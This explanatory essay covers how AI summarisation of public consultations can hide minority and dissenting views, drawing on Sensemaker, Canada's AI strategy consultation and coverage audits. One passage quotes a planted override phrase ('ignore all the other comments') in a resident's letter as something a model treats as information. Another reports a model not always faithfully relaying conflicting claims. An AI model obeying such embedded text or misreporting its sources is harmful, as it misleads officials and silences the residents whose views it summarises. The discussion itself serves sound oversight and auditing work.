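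They saw great promise in summarizing, but the limit on how much text Claude could read at once affected the quality of the results. Current models can read 200 letters at once, so that limit no longer matters for Mill Street. Predicted votes are still risky for small groups, because a model that fills in a missing vote from the views of similar people will tend to miss the person who disagrees with them.

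### How Sensemaker works

Sensemaker is an open-source toolkit for the same kind of conversation. It comes from Jigsaw, an incubator within Google. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* describes version 1.0.0, which works in stages:

1. **Finding topics.** A language model, by default one of Google's Gemini models, reads the statements and lists topics and subtopics. The organiser can supply a list instead.
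2. **Sorting.** The model assigns each statement to one or more topics.
3. **Finding themes.** For each subtopic, the model describes up to five themes. It uses only the text of the statements and ignores the votes.
4. **Marking agreement.** A program uses only the votes to pick the statements with the clearest agreement and the clearest disagreement. It leaves out any statement with fewer than 20 votes. The model then summarizes the chosen statements, with citations that let readers check the text and the vote counts.
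5. **Writing the overview.** The model combines the summaries of the topics and themes. The overview doesn't draw on the sections about agreement.

Keeping the fourth stage separate is a good design because it prevents the model from adding a consensus that the votes don't show. The 20-vote minimum also stops two votes in favor from looking like broad support. But it can exclude statements that arrive too late to get enough votes, however strongly people feel about them. If a Mill Street resident raised the parking problem on the last evening and 15 people voted, the statement could still appear among the themes, but not as a point of agreement or disagreement.

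The percentage in "Arts and Culture (17%)" is the share of statements that concern that topic, so a resident who submits ten statements counts ten times. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a statement can belong to several topics. The overview also lists the five subtopics with the most statements. On Polis, the number of statements is a poor measure of how many people care about a subtopic, because the guidance tells organisers to reject duplicates. A parking statement that 150 people endorsed would still count as one statement, and its subtopic might not make the list.

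Sensemaker labels agreement on each subtopic from "high" to "low" relative to the other subtopics in the same conversation, so people may still agree about most of a subtopic labeled "low".

To check that claims match their sources, Jigsaw evaluated the model's output for invented content both by hand and with AI raters. It also reran the sorting and found that statements landed in the same topics about 90% of the time. That is fairly stable, but it matters for small counts. If each of twelve parking statements independently had a 90% chance of landing in the same topic again, the chance that all twelve would do so is

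$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$$

A count that looks exact can therefore be inaccurate. For a group this small, a person should read the statements and check the number.

### Bowling Green

The best-known use of Sensemaker was in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in February and March 2025. Warren County expected its population to double within 25 years and asked people what they wanted for the area. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* reports that nearly 8,000 residents took part on Polis. They submitted thousands of ideas and voted more than a million times. Sensemaker sorted and summarized the ideas, and a design studio turned the results into an interactive public report.

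The 20-vote minimum probably excluded few ideas. Even if residents had submitted 10,000 ideas, each would have received 100 votes on average. In a smaller consultation, the same minimum would be more likely to exclude late or obscure statements.

Jigsaw surveyed local leaders afterwards, and 90% of those who answered said they understood better what the community wanted. They estimated that the report saved them an average of 28 days of reading. This is good evidence that leaders found the report useful, but someone who hasn't read the submissions can't tell what a summary left out. Jigsaw could have run a stronger test by giving a few leaders a random sample of the original ideas and asking what they learned that wasn't in the report.

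The organisers distributed publicity in several languages, but Jigsaw had built and tested the toolkit for English. A council with residents who write in other languages should check how the summarizer handles their statements before relying on the summary.

### Who felt unrepresented?

Jigsaw has also asked participants what they thought of a summary. With the Napolitan Institute, it ran a series of conversations called We the People. Over 2,500 Americans gave their views in their own words, responded to each other and voted on propositions an AI had drawn from the discussions. According to Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, over 90% felt that the summary represented their opinions, and nearly 80% felt they understood other views better.

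This is a high figure, and asking participants is the right approach. Jigsaw doesn't say who the rest were, though, and the answer makes a big difference. Let $S$ be the share of all participants who felt represented and $m$ the share who belong to some group. At least this share of the group must have felt represented:

$$\text{minimum share} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1 - S}{m}\right)$$

If 90% of the 200 Mill Street residents felt represented, 20 did not. Those 20 could be exactly the 12 parking objectors and the 8 who worry about fire engines. In any group that makes up 10% or less of the residents, it is possible that no one felt represented. Among the 58 plain opponents, who are 29% of the residents, at least about 66% must have felt represented.

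Unusual opinions scored lower in DeliberationBank, which gives some reason to expect that the dissatisfied tenth of We the People participants held unusual views. But they may have been spread at random across viewpoints, or may include people who disliked the topic or the software. Jigsaw could settle this by publishing the satisfaction figure separately for people who voted against the majority on most propositions.

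### When an AI restates somebody's dissent

A summary can report a dissenter's point correctly and still leave the dissenter feeling worse. Lee, Hwang and colleagues saw something like this in live discussions (*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, 2026). They put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups made decisions such as whom to promote to team leader. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one, and the junior knew the seniors would decide on a bonus.

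Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, an AI agent based on GPT-4o posted its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which the AI paraphrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell which messages came from the junior. The juniors' average ratings, from 1 to 7, were as follows:

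| Junior's rating | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also restated the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (feeling free to disagree) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The hidden channel did not make juniors feel safer, though the researchers had expected it to. The interviews suggest why. Several seniors said they ignored the AI because it was an AI, so the juniors watched the group dismiss their ideas without being able to defend them. Some juniors also felt less ownership of what the AI posted, and one complained that it had conveyed the idea "too formally". Juniors typed more in these discussions, but the increase was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

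The experiment doesn't show that summaries harm dissenters. Only twelve juniors used the hidden channel, in role-played hierarchies with strangers. A written consultation should be easier on dissenters, because nobody watches the council read the page and the summary doesn't present the objection as the AI's idea.

It does suggest two precautions. The page should attribute the parking objection to twelve residents, because readers may dismiss the objection as the machine's opinion if the wording is "The analysis identified a possible access issue." The council should also let the writers see and correct the wording before publication. Lee and colleagues similarly recommend letting people preview, edit and approve what the AI will post for them.

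### What AI developers ask of their models

A council that gives the model no instructions about minority views relies on its default behaviour, which the developer tries to shape with published rules. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action.

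Under its constitution, Claude should not create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective framing, and should avoid being deliberately vague. On contested political questions, it should give balanced information and use neutral terms, but it is not asked to create false balance where the evidence is clear. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's honesty rules as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Under the Spec, models should also act with care, which includes following relevant professional norms.

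These rules cover models' behaviour in general, so applying them to group summaries takes some inference:

| What the developer asks for | What it probably implies on Mill Street |
|---|---|
| No false impressions through selective framing (Anthropic) | Don't reduce "the only step-free parking" to "access concerns" |
| Balance on contested questions, but no false balance on clear facts (Anthropic) | Report both sides of the closure, and correct the claim about fire engines |
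| Truthfulness about what the model does and is unsure of (OpenAI) | Say which letters the model refused to process or couldn't classify |
| Following professional norms (OpenAI) | Treat a resident's misunderstanding as a consultation analyst would, and don't ignore it |

Neither developer's rules, as described here, fix how much space a 6% minority should get, so that depends on the organiser's instructions. Anthropic calls businesses that build on Claude "operators" and asks Claude to treat their reasonable instructions much as an employee treats a manager's, within limits that protect users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* from September 2025 list a formal order of authority: the Spec's fixed rules, then system, developer and user instructions, then default guidelines. Mowshowitz reports that this hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged.

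In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI gave a reason for deferring to instructions. If models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. This is sensible, but it means a council could probably tell either model to report only the main themes and so leave out the parking objection without breaking a rule. An instruction to make the responses sound more supportive than they were is harder to reconcile with the rules on honesty.

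The council gives the instructions, while a resident's letter is only material for the task. Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions inside documents as information, which protects the summary from a letter containing "ignore all the other comments". But protections for users may not extend to residents or to the councillors who read the finished page, because neither group talks to the model.

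The wording of the request also matters. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. This seems to apply when an official asks the model why the closure would block fire engines, since the question assumes that the residents' mistaken claim is true.

Published rules also describe what developers want, which models don't always do. In the study by Zahraei and colleagues, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not always faithfully report claims that conflicted with what models had learned. The council should therefore write its own instructions about counts, merging, corrections and withheld letters, and publish them with the summary.

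### Two summaries of Mill Street

Here is an invented summary of the 200 submissions that smooths over the differences:

> Residents broadly welcomed the closure of Mill Street, which would make it safer for children. Some raised concerns about access and parking, while others mentioned emergency services and community relations. Overall, residents want a street that is safe and accessible for everyone.

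And here is one that flags them, in which each count would link to the submissions that the council can publish:

> The council received 200 distinct submissions from people who chose to write, so the numbers don't measure opinion in the whole town. A submission can count towards more than one of the following figures. Closing Mill Street to cars was supported by 118 submissions, for reasons including safety for children and cyclists, and opposed by 58, for reasons including a fear that shops would lose trade. Twelve objected that the closure would remove the only step-free parking. Eight objected that it would block fire engines, which it would not, because fire crews can lower the bollards (plan, page 7). Two complained of noise at night. Four blamed an ethnic group for problems on the street and took no side on the closure, and the council has withheld their wording. The council also received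 60 copies of a letter opposing the closure, which it could not trace to individuals and left out of the totals.

"Residents broadly welcomed" describes a 59% majority as if it were close to unanimous. The smooth version also describes all 78 opponents of the closure as having "concerns", so it never mentions that anyone opposes it. A councillor who read it would think that better signs and a few adjustments would satisfy them, and would be surprised by the opposition at the public meeting.

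The smooth version merges the parking objection into "access and parking" and loses the step-free detail. The flagged sentence keeps that detail, so the council can look for another step-free space before it votes.

The phrase "emergency services" doesn't repeat the false claim, but it leaves a doubt. The flagged version removes that doubt by including a correction and a page number.

The phrase "Community relations" hides the hostility of four letters, and the smooth version also omits the complaint about noise in two of them. The flagged version lists that complaint separately, so those two letters are counted twice and the entries add up to 202. The last note explains the double counting without identifying the two letters.

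No resident wrote the smooth version's closing sentence, and people on both sides could agree with it, so the flagged version leaves it out.

The smooth version also leaves out the 60 copied letters and the warning about who responded, so its readers may take "residents" to mean the whole town.

Flagging makes the second summary more than three times as long, and the bullet points make large and small groups look alike. Starting each entry with its count and putting the largest groups first should reduce the second problem. If the council had room for only one more sentence in the smooth version, it should add "Twelve residents would lose the only step-free parking", because that is the problem the council could most easily make worse without knowing.

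## Checking a summary against what people submitted

The flagged summary of Mill Street is visibly more detailed than the smooth one, but only someone who has read the submissions can tell whether it is complete. An official can reread 200 letters and compare them with the summary, but a national consultation receives too many submissions for that and needs another method.

### Canada's AI strategy consultation

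In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, spent 30 days asking what the country's next AI strategy should contain. It asked 26 questions and received about 64,600 responses from 11,383 respondents. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports that four language models (Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash) helped sort the responses into themes. People reviewed the results at several stages, aiming for the software to categorize at least 90% of responses correctly. Officials then drafted the report, paraphrasing some of the models' output and copying some of it directly.

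Like Jigsaw's 90% satisfaction figure, this target can hide problems that affect a small group. Software that misfiled only the twelve parking objections on Mill Street would still meet it, so an organiser should also measure the rate for the smallest themes.

The department published the raw responses along with its report. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa points out that this openness made the later criticism possible, and argues that it should become standard practice.

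The official report described the public as divided but gave no figures. The technology news site BetaKit used the data to check that description. Its article *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. A keyword count is crude, since a complaint that "ethical red tape" is strangling Canadian firms would count as language about harms. It also can't show whether a particular opinion reached the summary.

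### How the audit scores a submission

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, tried to measure that for each respondent. The audit covers two of the consultation's eight topics, "education and skills" and "safe AI and public trust". The official summary of each is six sentences long. The audit works as follows:

1. Join each person's answers on a topic into one text, and remove texts that are very short, in French, duplicated or off topic.
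2. Turn each remaining text, and each sentence of the official summary, into an embedding.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the text and every summary sentence. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0.
4. Keep the highest similarity as that person's coverage score.
5. Sort the texts into clusters and compare the scores.

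In symbols, the coverage of person $i$ is

$$c(i) = \max_{j}\ \cos(e_i, s_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the person's text and $s_j$ is the embedding of summary sentence $j$.

The main embeddings in the audit contain 3,072 numbers each, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose a letter about step-free parking on Mill Street has the embedding $(0.6, 0.8)$. The smooth summary has one sentence about children's safety, at $(1, 0)$, and another about "access and parking", at $(0.28, 0.96)$. All three have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products:

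$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.60$$

$$0.6 \times 0.28 + 0.8 \times 0.96 \approx 0.94$$

The letter's coverage is 0.94, the larger of the two scores. Taking the maximum makes sense because one good sentence is enough to report an objection, but here that score comes from a sentence that omits the words "step-free".

The first step can also exclude a minority. It left 5,253 records from 2,861 people, all in English, so the audit can't show how well the summaries represented people who answered in French.

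### Why the lengths must match

The paper's main comparison changed between versions. In the revised version, Mahajan compared the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length. The official summaries had higher average coverage, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model.

The version from April 2026 had reported the opposite, that the government's summaries represented people worse than randomly chosen submissions did, which would be a serious failure. For each topic, Mahajan repeatedly drew six submissions at random and treated them as the six sentences of a summary. On education, the official summary had an average coverage of 0.514, against 0.565 for the random submissions. On trust, the figures were 0.533 and 0.579.

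But that comparison was between single sentences and whole submissions, each of which could answer three questions. A longer text can cover more subjects, so it has more chances to resemble someone else's. A random submission also has the same form as the texts it is compared with, because they all answer the same questions.

Length can affect similarity even when the writers and subjects stay the same. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words and measured how similar the comments were to one another at each length. With the embedding model BGE, average similarity rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. With another model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. These experiments didn't include the OpenAI model behind Mahajan's main scores, so we can't use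 them to estimate how much of the April result came from length. But they show that an auditor has to rule length out, and that results may differ with a second embedding model.

Liu and Shu also offer an easy test. The auditor replaces every text with a random one of the same length and repeats the analysis. If the finding still appears, length is probably producing it, because the replacement texts have nothing else in common with the originals. Liu had earlier reported that conservative comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, while liberal ones changed far less. Replacing the comments with random ones of equal length reproduced 81% of that difference.

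The revised audit also shows that a summary of the same length could have covered the submissions better. Mahajan built extracts of that length from some of the submissions and tested them on others. Both the average score and the scores of the worst-covered people improved. This is a fair test of the score, but the officials weren't trying to maximise coverage, and their summary had to be readable. Sentences copied from several letters might cover more opinions but be confusing to read together.

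### Which opinions scored low

In the revised version, low coverage was concentrated in a few areas, especially criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and oversight. In several other areas, few or no records fell below the cut-off. The April version gives shares for individual clusters:

| Cluster | Topic | Share below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 88.1% |
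| Critique of educational technology | Education | 78.6% |
| A cluster in favour of regulation | Trust | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 40.3% |
| Holistic education and community engagement | Education | 34.5% |
| One sceptical cluster | Trust | 0.7% |
| Workforce skills | Education | 0.0% |

Mahajan concluded in April that the summaries excluded dissent. The top of the table fits that conclusion, but half of a cluster that wanted regulation also scored low, and almost nobody in one sceptical cluster did. The likely explanation is that the official text's section on trust includes the sentence "Many expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI", followed by a demand for strict regulation, so many sceptics had a sentence close to their own. A cluster's score seems to depend on whether the summary mentions its subject, not just on whether its members like AI.

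Comparing the responses with the official summary also supports the embedding-based finding on educational technology. Some people in that cluster questioned whether AI belonged in education at all, and worried about companies exploiting pupils' data or capturing the school system. The official section on education opens with the claim that respondents "had a clear view" of the skills Canada needs. It lists job losses, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency" as concerns, but leaves out that some respondents rejected the premise, which one more sentence could have covered.

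Shortening a summary again can remove views that the first version kept. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, the web page that introduces the report, reduces the section on trust to three bullet points. These include calls for oversight, enforcement and AI literacy, and risks such as bias and job loss, but not the "strong skepticism". An organiser should check every version that people are likely to read, including the press release.

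### What a low score proves

The April version described 16.9% of people on education and 15.3% on trust as "effectively excluded". These figures come almost entirely from the choice of cut-off, which was one standard deviation below the average score. In any roughly bell-shaped set of scores,

$$P(\text{score} < \text{mean} - 1 \text{ standard deviation}) \approx 0.16$$

About 16% of people would therefore count as "excluded" whether the summary was excellent or terrible. If a better summary raised everyone's coverage by 0.2, the average and the cut-off would also rise by 0.2, and the same people would fall below the cut-off. With a cut-off half a standard deviation below the average, a bell curve would put 31% of people below it, and Mahajan found 31.8% on education and 26.4% on trust. The differences between clusters are more informative, because the cut-off doesn't determine which people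 fall below it. The clusters also ranked in the same order at every cut-off Mahajan tried.

Those differences are only as reliable as the similarity scores, which follow topic more closely than stance. In one example from *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026), a survey participant wrote that something "should be legal" and that religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reversed the opinion, but the reversed text still had a similarity of 0.87 to the original. A text that expressed the same opinion in different words scored only 0.82.

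Blair and colleagues repeated this with 875 sets of texts that they had designed to fool the models. The model all-mpnet-base, which Mahajan used to double-check the April results, placed the matching opinion closer than the reversed one only 8.2% of the time. On real participants' preferences, the same model was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Telling the model which side to look for may not solve the problem. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, asked three models to find arguments that supported or attacked a claim. In one test, 39.7% of the arguments the best model retrieved were on the right topic but the wrong side. Extra training cut this to 2% on similar material, so a specially trained model might be better at checking summaries.

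In the Canadian audit, a person who wants AI out of schools could get a high score because the official summary has a sentence about integrating AI education into schools. The audit may miss some of the worst losses this way. It can also wrongly flag a view as missing when the summary reports it in more general words. Mahajan gives the example of "AI will destroy the teaching profession" becoming "concerns about job displacement", and treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion. A person has to decide whether the general wording is good enough. Here it probably isn't, because a minister could respond to job displacement with retraining without thinking about teachers.

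Scores also varied with writing style. The shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower than comparable longer ones. Officials or models may have overlooked them, or this embedding model may give short texts lower scores. Responses with hesitant wording scored slightly higher, by 0.003 on education and 0.014 on trust. This is weak evidence against the idea that summarizers overlook people for writing hesitantly, although assertive responses gained slightly more.

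The April version also compared key phrases. About four fifths of the phrases in the official summaries came from participants, but only 13% to 18% of the participants' phrases appeared in the summaries. Mahajan called this pattern "inconsistent with good-faith compression". However, the program took 30 phrases from each summary and more than 2,200 from the submissions on each topic. Even an honest six-sentence summary would borrow most of its phrases and leave out most of what people wrote.

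A summary can score well on coverage and badly with DeliberationBank's judge, or the reverse, because coverage measures similarity between texts, while the judge is meant to predict whether people would feel represented.

### People and software share the responsibility

Mahajan attributed the gaps in April to "a structural property of neural summarization". The Canadian data can't establish this, because people reviewed the models' work and officials drafted the published text. The objections to educational technology could have disappeared when a model listed the themes, when another model sorted the responses, or when an official shortened a paragraph. There is also no summary written entirely by people to compare with. Scassa notes that people slant summaries all the time, though describing a technical process can make the result look more objective than it is.

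Publishing the output of each stage would show where an opinion went missing. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost complains that the department did not disclose its prompts, thresholds or procedures for human review. Without these, outsiders who notice a missing opinion can't tell what to fix.

### How the expert disagreement was softened

The department used the same approach to summarize 32 reports from a task force of 28 experts. For *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist uploaded all 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the major themes and areas of disagreement. Compared with the results, the official summary consistently softened the experts' advice. For example, some experts wanted to move quickly on regulation, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage.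 The official summary presented trust as an agreed objective and left out most of this dispute.

Geist compared one AI-assisted summary with others, so the comparison alone can't show which was closer to the reports. The request for areas of disagreement also encouraged the models to find some. If the department asked its models only for common themes, the difference in prompts could explain much of the contrast.

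A human reading supports the criticism, though. For BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, a reporter read all 348 pages. The experts largely agreed on what was wrong, but their proposals varied widely and sometimes conflicted. Daniel Debow of Build Canada wanted AI rules to be "clear and lightweight". Mary Wells of the University of Waterloo wanted "red lines" for the riskiest uses and an independent body to monitor the government's use of AI. The official summary reports "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulation. Both experts might accept that phrase, but a minister reading it wouldn't learn that there was a choice to make.

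On public money, the official summary mentions support for both grants and better procurement, but it similarly doesn't explain that some experts wanted fewer grants and more procurement. BetaKit reports that Sonia Sennik of Creative Destruction Lab favoured "procurement over grants", and that James Neufeld of Samdesk thought grants often tied up talent in "zombie" companies.

The charge of false consensus is less convincing for the public responses, because ISED wrote that stakeholders "were divided between optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks". But in its conclusion, ISED claimed a "general consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance, supported by standards, audits and AI literacy. Scassa finds this consensus rather convenient, since it matches the direction the government was probably already taking.

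A coverage audit could easily miss this kind of softening. A sentence about trust and regulation is close in topic to reports on both sides, so both would score well even if the summary left out their disagreement.

### Checks an organiser can run

An organiser can still use coverage scores to decide what to read. After separating the submissions by stance, as in the audit of question lists, the organiser can cluster each side by subject and score each submission with at least two embedding models. Within each cluster, a person should read the lowest-scoring submissions and mark whether the summary reports their main point clearly, vaguely or not at all. A cluster's average score isn't enough, because it can hide the omission of twelve parking objections in a group of 78 opponents. The same person should also check a few high-scoring submissions, since a submission can score 0.94 even when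 the summary reports its point vaguely.

To test whether the process would catch a rare opinion, the organiser can plant one. On Mill Street, the council could take a copy of the 200 submissions and add an invented letter:

> The school minibus can only turn round at the top of Mill Street.

The council would run the whole process on the altered copy and check whether the summary mentions the minibus. If it doesn't, the saved output of each stage shows where the minibus was dropped. Running the test with and without the human reviewers separates their mistakes from the software's. The reviewers shouldn't know which letter is invented, and the council must never publish a summary made from the altered copy.

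A single success proves little, because a model may keep the minibus in one run and drop it in the next. Suppose the process loses the planted view with probability $d$. The chance that it survives $n$ independent runs in a row is $(1-d)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest loss rate that $n$ successes leave plausible:

$$d = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After ten successes in a row, the loss rate could still be as high as 26%. After thirty, it could be as high as about 10%. The council can automate most of these runs and use human reviewers for only a few.

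The test is only useful if the planted letters resemble real ones. A clear sentence about a minibus is easier to notice than the same point in the middle of an angry page about bin collections, so the council should try several versions. It should also plant letters that take opposing positions in similar words, as Blair and colleagues did when they reversed opinions while keeping most of the words. One letter might support the closure if the minibus can still turn, and another might oppose the closure even then. A summary that reports only "concerns about the school minibus" fails the test because it leaves out the disagreement over the closure.

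Participants can find losses that nobody thought to test for. The software that accompanies Mahajan's audit can produce pages where people check whether a summary represented their submission. The council could do the same by email. It should contact the twelve parking objectors, the people with the lowest scores and a random sample of everyone else. It should ask each person which sentence reports their main point and what is missing from it. Asking how satisfied they are would mix their opinion of the summary with their feelings about the closure. Those who reply may not be typical, so the council should publish the response rate for each group next to the answers.

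People who want to check the summary on behalf of others will need more than the draft, but publishing every letter risks identifying the people who wrote them. The Canadian department removed respondents' names, but Attard-Frost points out that the data still contained personal stories and descriptions of jobs and employers that might identify someone. The council could publish redacted letters and let an independent reviewer read the originals in confidence. The Mill Street consultation is both sensitive and local, and People Powered's *Using AI after a participatory process finishes* recommends more human review in either case.

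This checking has to happen while the council can still change the page. Mahajan's first audit appeared two months after the Canadian report, and the government released its strategy in June 2026, as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) recounts. The Mill Street vote might come only a week after publication.
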